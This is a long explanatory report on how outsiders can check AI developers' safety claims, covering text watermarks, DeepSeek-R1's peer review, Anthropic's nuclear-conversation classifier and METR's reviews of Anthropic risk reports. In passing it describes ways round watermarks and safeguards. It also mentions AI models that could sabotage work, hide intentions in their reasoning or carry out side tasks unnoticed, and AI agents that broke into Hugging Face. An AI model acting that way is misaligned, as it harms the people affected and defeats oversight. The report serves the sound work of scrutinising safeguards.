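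Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a smaller trial that others could examine. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked Gemma answers to 3,000 questions, judging their grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality, and showed no significant preference on any of these measures. The team published the answers and ratings, but this trial covers a much smaller model than the Gemini trial and only one kind of question. Neither trial tested how well Google recognises real Gemini text after people have copied, shortened and edited it.

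Outsiders can use their own keys to test how the method performs, but because the product's key is secret, they can't find out how often Google's own detector wrongly flags human writing, or what share of Gemini's answers is long and varied enough to carry a clear mark. They also have to trust a company that promises not to use its watermark to trace people, because a developer could in principle give each customer a different key and readers of the text would see no difference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives this assurance about its own watermark in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

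### What tests of the watermark found

Google DeepMind had already disclosed the main weaknesses of SynthID-Text in May 2024, when it explained that the watermark survives light editing but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. Dathathri and colleagues also list forgery and removal as open problems.

*Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, by ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, tests how well an attacker without the key can forge the watermark by collecting many marked answers and imitating their pattern. With 30,000 queries to the model and the rule against repeated contexts switched on, the forgeries succeeded 4% of the time. With 90,000 queries they succeeded 15% of the time, and a stronger detector that learns from examples reduced this to 5%. The lab concluded that forgery may still be possible but costs much more.

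Because SynthID-Text's method was public, Omidi, Dong and Wang could prove in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that its simplest detector, which takes the plain average of the scores, has a weakness an attacker could exploit. The *Nature* paper had not explained this weakness. Dathathri and colleagues had proposed several other ways to score a passage and used a learned one for most of their experiments, so the finding is a reason to choose the detector carefully.

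Rewriting is a much bigger problem than forgery. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested three watermarks as possible evidence in court. SynthID-Text's detector gave a firm positive for only 20% of the marked texts before anyone altered them, and it wrongly flagged 5.4% of human texts. Of the 59 texts it had caught, it still recognised only one after a program paraphrased them. No detections of the other two watermarks survived paraphrasing. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which the detection rate for SynthID-Text fell to about 50% after paraphrasing and 23% after translation.

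The 20% rate on untouched text may have more to do with the toolkit's settings than with the method, because the test used MarkLLM, a third-party toolkit with its own version of SynthID-Text, instead of Google's detector. The paraphrasing result is easier to believe, because other teams have found the same with other watermarks. *VOW* (2026), for example, reports that none of the schemes it evaluated remained reliably detectable after an AI model paraphrased the text.

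Rival developers have also compared their watermarks with SynthID-Text. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that their watermark is easier to detect than SynthID-Text's. They had an interest in that result, but readers can repeat the comparison because both methods are public.

### Who marks text now, and who can read the marks

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI followed in October with its own method, textGrain, for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union. Business customers elsewhere can switch it on.

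OpenAI published more exact figures than its competitors. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, it caught about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those of 400 tokens, according to Desmarais in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*. The passages were answers to psychology questions, and the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 adds that the detector did much worse on mathematics, where the model has fewer ways to phrase an answer. In another test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. One changed word can spoil several scores because each score depends on the words before it.

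Even a 1% error rate matters when many people are innocent. If a university checked 1,000 essays that students had written themselves, it would wrongly flag about ten.

OpenAI has also published a technical report on textGrain, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analysed the method mathematically the same month. With some older watermarks, a model tends to give the same answer when a user repeats a question. textGrain lets a developer set how much variety to give up for a stronger mark, and the analysis finds that this makes the mark harder to detect.

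Hardly anyone outside the companies can read these marks. OpenAI lets the public check whether images and audio came from its tools, but it gives the text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that the detector's limitations call for outside help in judging its reliability. This resembles tiered access at *Science*, except that the company whose claim is being tested also chooses the testers. Anthropic promised a detector in August 2026 without giving a date. On 2 December, Byrne's *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* (2026) reported that big technology companies were still struggling to let people check text. Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early version of this kind of watermark in 2022 and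 later left OpenAI, told Byrne that he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detectors.

Separate keys make the problem worse. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines 100 companies that all run the same free model, each with its own key. A reader who wants to know where a post came from would have to ask all 100. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports that an EU code of practice requires detectors to work together by 2 February 2027.

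### The European law that requires marking

The companies acted when they did because of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required anyone who provides a system that generates text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that a machine can recognise it as artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

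Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026) explains that the duty applies only as far as marking is "technically feasible". So the law relies on technical claims like those in the SynthID-Text paper, but it sets no minimum standard for detection. The voluntary code of practice adds some detail, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. It exempts very short texts. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, put the limit at 200 tokens after discussion with the major providers. At that length, OpenAI's detector still misses one marked passage in five under favourable conditions.

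The legal duty and the watermark also cover different text. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes that the Act exempts text that an AI model has only proofread, while Claude's mark can flag it. Anthropic replies in effect that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's own words to register, though heavy editing does leave a mark. The Act also lets a publisher print an article written entirely by AI without a visible label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Checking for the watermark therefore can't establish that anyone broke a rule or that a human wrote the text.

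### DeepSeek-R1: published reviews and a model anyone can download

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature* on 17 September, after outsiders had had eight months to test the model. In an accompanying editorial, the journal observed that none of the most widely used language models had faced independent review at a research journal. It criticised developers for choosing tests that make their models look good and for publishing too little about the risks of new models.

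*Nature* printed the whole exchange between the referees and DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025), the exchange shows that DeepSeek supplied details on both points, including how it had kept test questions out of the training data. A model that has seen the questions before may score well only because it remembers the answers.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, in response to review, the DeepSeek team toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it was trained on and its safety. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, called the process "a very welcome precedent" and said that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether these systems are dangerous.

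Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that DeepSeek tested R1 and an earlier model, V3, with standard benchmarks and its own tests, and found that open models are particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. A company that wanted only good publicity could have left out this unflattering result, and Dunbrack's experience shows that a *Nature* referee can't always make an author comply with a request.

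Open weights let sceptics test R1 beyond what the referees asked. They can try their own dangerous requests, rerun the standard benchmarks and publish the results without asking DeepSeek. The downloaded file doesn't change, so a 2025 finding about it still holds in 2026. Researchers do use this freedom. *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* tested a much smaller model from the R1 family without DeepSeek's involvement, though the task has little to do with safety.

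Open weights do not include the training data, however. Without it, outsiders can't retrain the model from scratch or search the data for leaked test questions, so they have to trust DeepSeek's account of how it kept those questions out. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique of the R1 paper, raises both problems and argues that the safety evaluations were too limited. Anyone with the weights can run more safety tests, but checking the training data would require DeepSeek's cooperation.

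## The nuclear-conversation classifier Anthropic built with the US government

On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) for conversations with its chatbot Claude. It flags conversations that look like attempts to develop a nuclear weapon, and should not flag a student's question about how a reactor works. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Unlike DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and test, the classifier can be tested by almost nobody because it draws on knowledge that US law keeps secret.

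The public evidence consists mainly of three percentages that Anthropic reported from preliminary tests on invented prompts. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

### How the two sides built it without sharing secrets

NNSA's experts know which questions would help someone build a bomb, but they could not simply share that knowledge with Anthropic because much of it is classified. Anthropic could not simply give NNSA its users' conversations with Claude because it has to protect their privacy.

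The work began in April 2024 with red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for an advanced model. There they could presumably ask it questions that they could not have entered on the public website.

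After a year of this, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build a classifier.

They then needed test conversations that both sides could see. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

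Suppose that in one round the classifier fails to flag a question that sounds like routine engineering. An official can tell Anthropic that this was a mistake without explaining why the question matters, although each correction reveals a little about which subjects involve secrets.

The classifier can't learn a warning sign from the list if the sign is too secret to include. NNSA could look for such gaps by running prompts that draw on classified knowledge through a copy of the classifier on its own secure computers, but Anthropic describes no such test. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it had already used the prompts behind the final figures to correct the classifier. If it had, the scores are probably too high, as they may be for the patched DNA-screening tools.

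### What zero false positives can prove

A false positive is a harmless conversation that the classifier flags. A result of zero false positives is stronger evidence if the test included more harmless prompts, and readers can estimate how many it included from the published percentages.

The classifier flagged no harmless prompts, so all its errors were harmful prompts it missed. These misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). A test of 316 prompts, with 12 misses among 231 harmful ones, would give exactly the published figures and leave 85 harmless prompts. The true number of harmless prompts may differ somewhat, but it was probably between 80 and 90 if the total was only slightly above 300.

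If the classifier wrongly flags a share p of harmless conversations, the chance that it passes all n harmless test prompts is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. With 85 harmless prompts, the limit is about 3.5%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a 43% chance of passing all 85 (0.99^85).

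The table applies the rule to a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The last column assumes another 100 harmful conversations, of which the classifier catches 95.

| True false-positive rate | Harmless prompts, none flagged, that would rule out a higher rate | Wrong flags per million harmless conversations | Share of all flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 85 | 35,000 | about 1 in 370 |
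| 1% | 300 | 10,000 | about 1 in 110 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

The true false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.5%, so the test can't show whether the classifier would rarely flag harmless conversations or would overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. Conversations about cooking or tax are much less likely to be flagged, and Anthropic says that nuclear conversations are rare, so the total number of false alarms may be small. But the rule of three assumes that the test prompts were a random sample of real conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and that real traffic was "more complex and surprising", so the real rate could be above 3.5%.

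A larger test would have been possible. For another set of filters, Anthropic generated 10,000 attack prompts, more than 40 times the number of harmful prompts in the nuclear test. Checking prompts near the line between physics homework and weapons work requires NNSA's experts, and their time may have limited the size of the test. But Anthropic could run 30,000 school physics exam questions without the agency, because recognizing those as harmless doesn't require a security clearance.

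The overall accuracy of 96.2%, which Anthropic rounded to 96% in its announcement, is the least informative of the three figures because it depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. In the test, that share was nearly three quarters. If only one real conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a program that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

The detection rate is based on more prompts. If 219 of 231 is right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%, again assuming that the prompts resemble real attempts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the 5.2% miss rate as harmless conversations that the classifier flagged, and later corrected this. As with the DNA orders, someone who kept trying would probably get something past the classifier but trip it on other attempts. Those detections matter more for a tool that looks for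 suspicious users than for one that only blocks single answers.

### What happened with real users

Anthropic deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental part of its system for detecting misuse. It produced false positives when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, flagging people who were only discussing the news. Another tool, hierarchical summarisation, then analysed several flagged conversations together and correctly identified them as harmless.

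A second check of this kind makes a high false-positive rate easier to tolerate. In a later system of filters for Claude, Anthropic screens every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute and sends whatever it flags to a more accurate one that uses more. The first classifier can raise more false alarms because a flag leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. The nuclear classifier may work well in such a chain, but the three percentages cover the classifier alone. A person whose chat about the news gets a second check also loses some privacy, even if that check clears it.

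Anthropic's best evidence from live use is an accidental blind test. Some of its red-teamers, who didn't know that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the testers sent, and they may not write prompts the way a careful spy would.

Nobody is well placed to count the harmful conversations that the classifier misses. They aren't flagged for review. If Anthropic searched for them in a random sample of chats, its staff would have to judge them without NNSA's classified knowledge, and NNSA doesn't see the chats.

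### Who can check the claim

Outsiders don't have the indicators, the test prompts, the classifier or its record of scores, so they can check little besides the arithmetic. Sending Claude suspicious questions wouldn't help much, because the classifier covers only some of the traffic and users may never learn that it flagged them.

NNSA can judge whether the indicators cover the real dangers and whether the labels are right, which no university laboratory could do. But Anthropic says it ran the test itself and sent the agency the results. The agency was therefore like the confidential reviewer who can check the count of refusals in a company's log but can't run the filter.

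No scientific paper, independent test or later performance figure for the classifier appears to be public as of early December 2026. Anthropic later listed the classifier among its past projects with the Energy Department when it announced a wider partnership on AI for science.

Some government bodies could test the classifier. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving continuing access to its systems to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, and to its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their involvement would not by itself make the evidence public, and the US government has also not published its framework for testing whole models.

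The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested Claude without Anthropic's help, though not on nuclear weapons. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how the agency's investigators got past the safeguards of Claude and three rival chatbots in spring 2026 and obtained information for attacks with explosives or on the power grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO withheld its prompts and methods, and agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic then asked for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results". Outside scientists could reasonably ask Anthropic for the same kind of detail about its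 nuclear classifier.

### The offer to other developers

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI. It called the partnership a blueprint that any developer could follow with NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. If a second company built its own classifier from NNSA's indicators and published the error rates, the public could compare them with Anthropic's.

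The blueprint suits companies that run their models on their own computers. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that filtering is extremely difficult for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 can run it without a filter.

Filters with open weights also exist. The subjects forbidden in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) include the design of nuclear or radiological weapons. A sceptic can download this filter and count its false alarms on 30,000 harmless questions, but an attacker can also download it and try different wordings in private until one gets through.

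### The case for keeping it secret

NNSA's indicators could help a bomb-maker directly, because a list of the questions that worry weapons experts shows which problems they think an amateur has to solve. The test results would be even more dangerous, because the dozen or so harmful prompts that the classifier missed are examples of how to ask without being flagged. The Paraphrase Project made the same judgement about its record of flagged and missed designs.

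Anthropic also couldn't release this material on its own authority. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Princeton CITP recalls John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. Because his sources were public, sceptics can argue that secrecy protects less than officials suppose. But he still had to find and assemble those sources, and a published list of indicators would shorten the search.

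These are strong reasons to withhold the indicators, the harmful prompts and the classifier itself. They don't apply to the number of harmless prompts in the test, the results of a larger test on harmless prompts or the share of live flags that were mistaken, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from them. The government's security clearances are already a form of tiered access, so cleared reviewers who work for neither Anthropic nor the Energy Department could inspect everything and publish a verdict.

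### Two parties who both gain from good news

Outside reviewers matter because both partners benefit if the classifier looks good. Anthropic can show customers and lawmakers that it takes the danger seriously, and NNSA can show that it is keeping up with a new technology. The two also do business with each other, as Anthropic has expanded its supply of Claude to all of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons under NNSA and has about 10,000 staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith", a general argument that fits this case well.

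A shared interest doesn't make the figures false. Anthropic volunteered the episode with the Middle East news, which shows that the classifier makes mistakes. It also disclosed a more serious failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic itself reported that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on conversations with contractors. The disclosure is evidence of Anthropic's candour, but the failure also shows that a good test score doesn't guarantee that a safeguard is switched on.

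On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration told all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude without restrictions, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). The order did not require Anthropic to switch off the classifier, which monitors the company's own customers. But if the review ended the NNSA's cooperation, Anthropic would have to update the classifier for newer models without help from anyone who knows the secrets it is meant to protect.

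## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the right to publish them

Nobody outside the partnership has publicly reviewed the nuclear classifier, but since 2025 Anthropic has let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) read the evidence for some of its other safety claims and write about it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, reviews Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses how dangerous its models are and argues that its safeguards are sufficient. What the public learns from these reviews depends on METR's publication rights, which determine what it may publish and whether Anthropic can edit or block it.

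### The claim about automated research

An AI model that could do its developer's research might speed up AI development so much that safety work could not keep up. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The claim did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model.

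Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the model could not fully automate AI research. It treated AI research, the field it knows best, as an early proxy for research in all other fields, and concluded that the risk was low in every field. Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so these tests could no longer show what the model was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

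METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the private material that Anthropic provided:

- an internal review of the risk report
- some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its own research
- the survey questions, and summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with some respondents
- details of how staff used the model, its scores on a combined benchmark index and examples of its mistakes

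METR could also draw on material it had seen for a review two months earlier, including the unredacted version of another Anthropic report, a draft of the internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic asked the 16 respondents whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps). Eleven chose the lowest answer, "unlikely". Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

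Anthropic then sent direct messages to the five who had not answered "unlikely". The company said they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

This was not quite accurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as negative, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought Anthropic should have reported that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after follow-up, and that one did not directly answer.

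Readers of Anthropic's system card, the document it publishes about a new model, could already learn that five people had first answered differently, but they could not have found the missing answer. METR had missed it too. In March, in a review of another Anthropic report that cited the same survey, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise only after Anthropic shared details of the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it published one review of the original text and one of the text as it expected Anthropic to revise it. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original.

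Anthropic checked only the answers that implied more risk. If any of the eleven who said "unlikely" had also misread the question and were thinking of a harder threshold, their mistakes would have stayed in the count while Anthropic corrected mistakes in the other direction. An employee might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

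The wording may have influenced respondents as well. At the top of the survey, Anthropic told them that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a higher tier of risk in its safety policy. The table containing the crucial question had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which METR thought might lead people to understate what the model could do. METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately at all, because it had learned from its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity how hard it is to get reliable estimates from the people involved.

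### Why "under 50%" cannot show a very low risk

The full text of the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey would therefore give the same result whether all fifteen thought there was a 1% chance that Opus 4.6 could do the job or a 45% chance. METR concluded that the answers to this question alone were compatible with anything from 0% to 50%. Asking more people would not narrow that range, although it would help to show whether the 16 were typical of Anthropic's researchers. METR suggested adding an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

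In Anthropic's defence, a 45% chance that a model can replace a junior researcher does not imply a 45% chance of catastrophe. If such a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be about one in 2,200 (0.45 × 0.001). But the one in a thousand figure would need its own justification. According to METR, Anthropic judged the risk on the basis that the model lacked the capability, so its argument depended mostly on the survey.

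METR also objected to the rest of the reasoning. A model might greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example if it did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. A company could then face much of the danger even though every respondent had correctly said that the model couldn't replace a researcher. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but it wanted an explicit argument, preferably with evidence from several fields.

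### Agreement for other reasons

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report. Anthropic's private details about the model's use and its mistakes helped, but METR also had to rely on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research.

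Anyone can check whether such reports exist, and METR publishes its method and its estimates of how long a task Claude models can handle. An outsider could therefore have reached the same conclusion without confidential access. That access was more useful for showing how weak Anthropic's argument was. METR could publish the survey's wording, so readers can judge that weakness for themselves.

Evidence from months of uneventful public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Such evidence is also unavailable for a model that a company uses only internally, and automated AI research would probably begin with such a model.

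### What Anthropic could change or block

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could say publicly whether it had done so. Anthropic made no redactions. It also had a general veto, so it could have blocked publication entirely. The two sides were still trying out the process, and METR said it wanted future agreements to drop the veto and allow only redactions.

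A veto can influence a reviewer even if it is never used, because the reviewer may soften a sentence to avoid a veto, and readers can't see this. METR had one protection, which was that Anthropic let it say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people would have noticed and asked why.

METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports, on varying terms. Both covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by hiding flaws in code.

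| Review published | Subject | Anthropic's power over METR's text | Changes to METR's text | METR's view of the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Check for confidential information | None | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Redactions and a general veto | One passage reworded | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Automated R&D by Opus 4.6 | Redactions and a general veto | None | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |

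Anthropic called the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run. It was published with an internal review and METR's external one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the most thorough checking of the three. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts matched. It managed only one interview before publication, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

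The checklist also led to a correction. Models like Claude write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of dropping them. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on this written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. By the final version, METR's list of significant issues had fallen from six to three. But METR had no direct way to check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into newer models.

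Private information sometimes counted against the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) discusses a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. Anthropic privately told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to suspect errors in the risk report's other experiments.

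METR also assessed the five redactions in Anthropic's March report, four made to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would do Anthropic some harm without helping the public much, but that the company could safely release part of one. The only change to METR's own review concealed details of how Anthropic had scaled up and trained Opus 4.6 compared with its predecessor.

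Judging redactions is useful, but a company can also leave evidence out of a report without marking the omission. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the R&D section, though the section relied heavily on private tests, monitoring and the survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

Reviewing a company's argument is also different from testing its systems. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, records that in March 2026 a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Like the official who wrote her own prompts for the chatbot filter, this tester did not have to rely on the company's account of how well its safeguards worked.

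METR extended its work to other developers that spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow improvements in AI. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams. Reuters reported that he wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI followed within days, promising outside evaluators "editorial independence".

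According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei attached the condition that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since almost nobody would want an evaluator to publish a security hole or a customer's data. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, made the more careful objection that decisions about redactions would be political and commercial, not technical.

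On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. They pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord, which Trump called "morally binding", does not specify how the reviews should work, who picks the reviewers or what they may publish.

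Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

### What the companies asked for in private

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks, who did not want to be named, said that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

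The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might protect trade secrets, but employees might be less frank in front of one. Some AI companies' existing contracts forbid evaluators to publish confidential information without the company's consent, according to one that Reuters saw.

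Anthropic replied that Reuters had not accurately described all of its discussions. It said that in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, the evaluators controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports until the two sides had established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose any major redactions.

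The two replies leave the companies with different amounts of control over what evaluators publish. A new evaluator that found a serious problem at Anthropic might need the company's permission to publish it. Under the terms OpenAI described, the evaluator could publish, but OpenAI could remove whatever it considered confidential, and it could define "confidential" broadly.

A company can also affect a report without removing any facts. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the AI platform, and METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They told readers that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and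 tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also acknowledged that their worry about deterring other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

### Three levels of access

On 15 October, Anthropic announced the terms for six METR employees who would work inside the company. Reuters reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal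 what the company removed.

This met part of a proposal METR had made the day before, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues.

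METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | Can it publish without Anthropic's approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow investigation | Material for one limited question | No |
| Wider access | More information | Yes, apart from redactions it can publicly dispute |
| Employee-like access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Yes, on similar terms |

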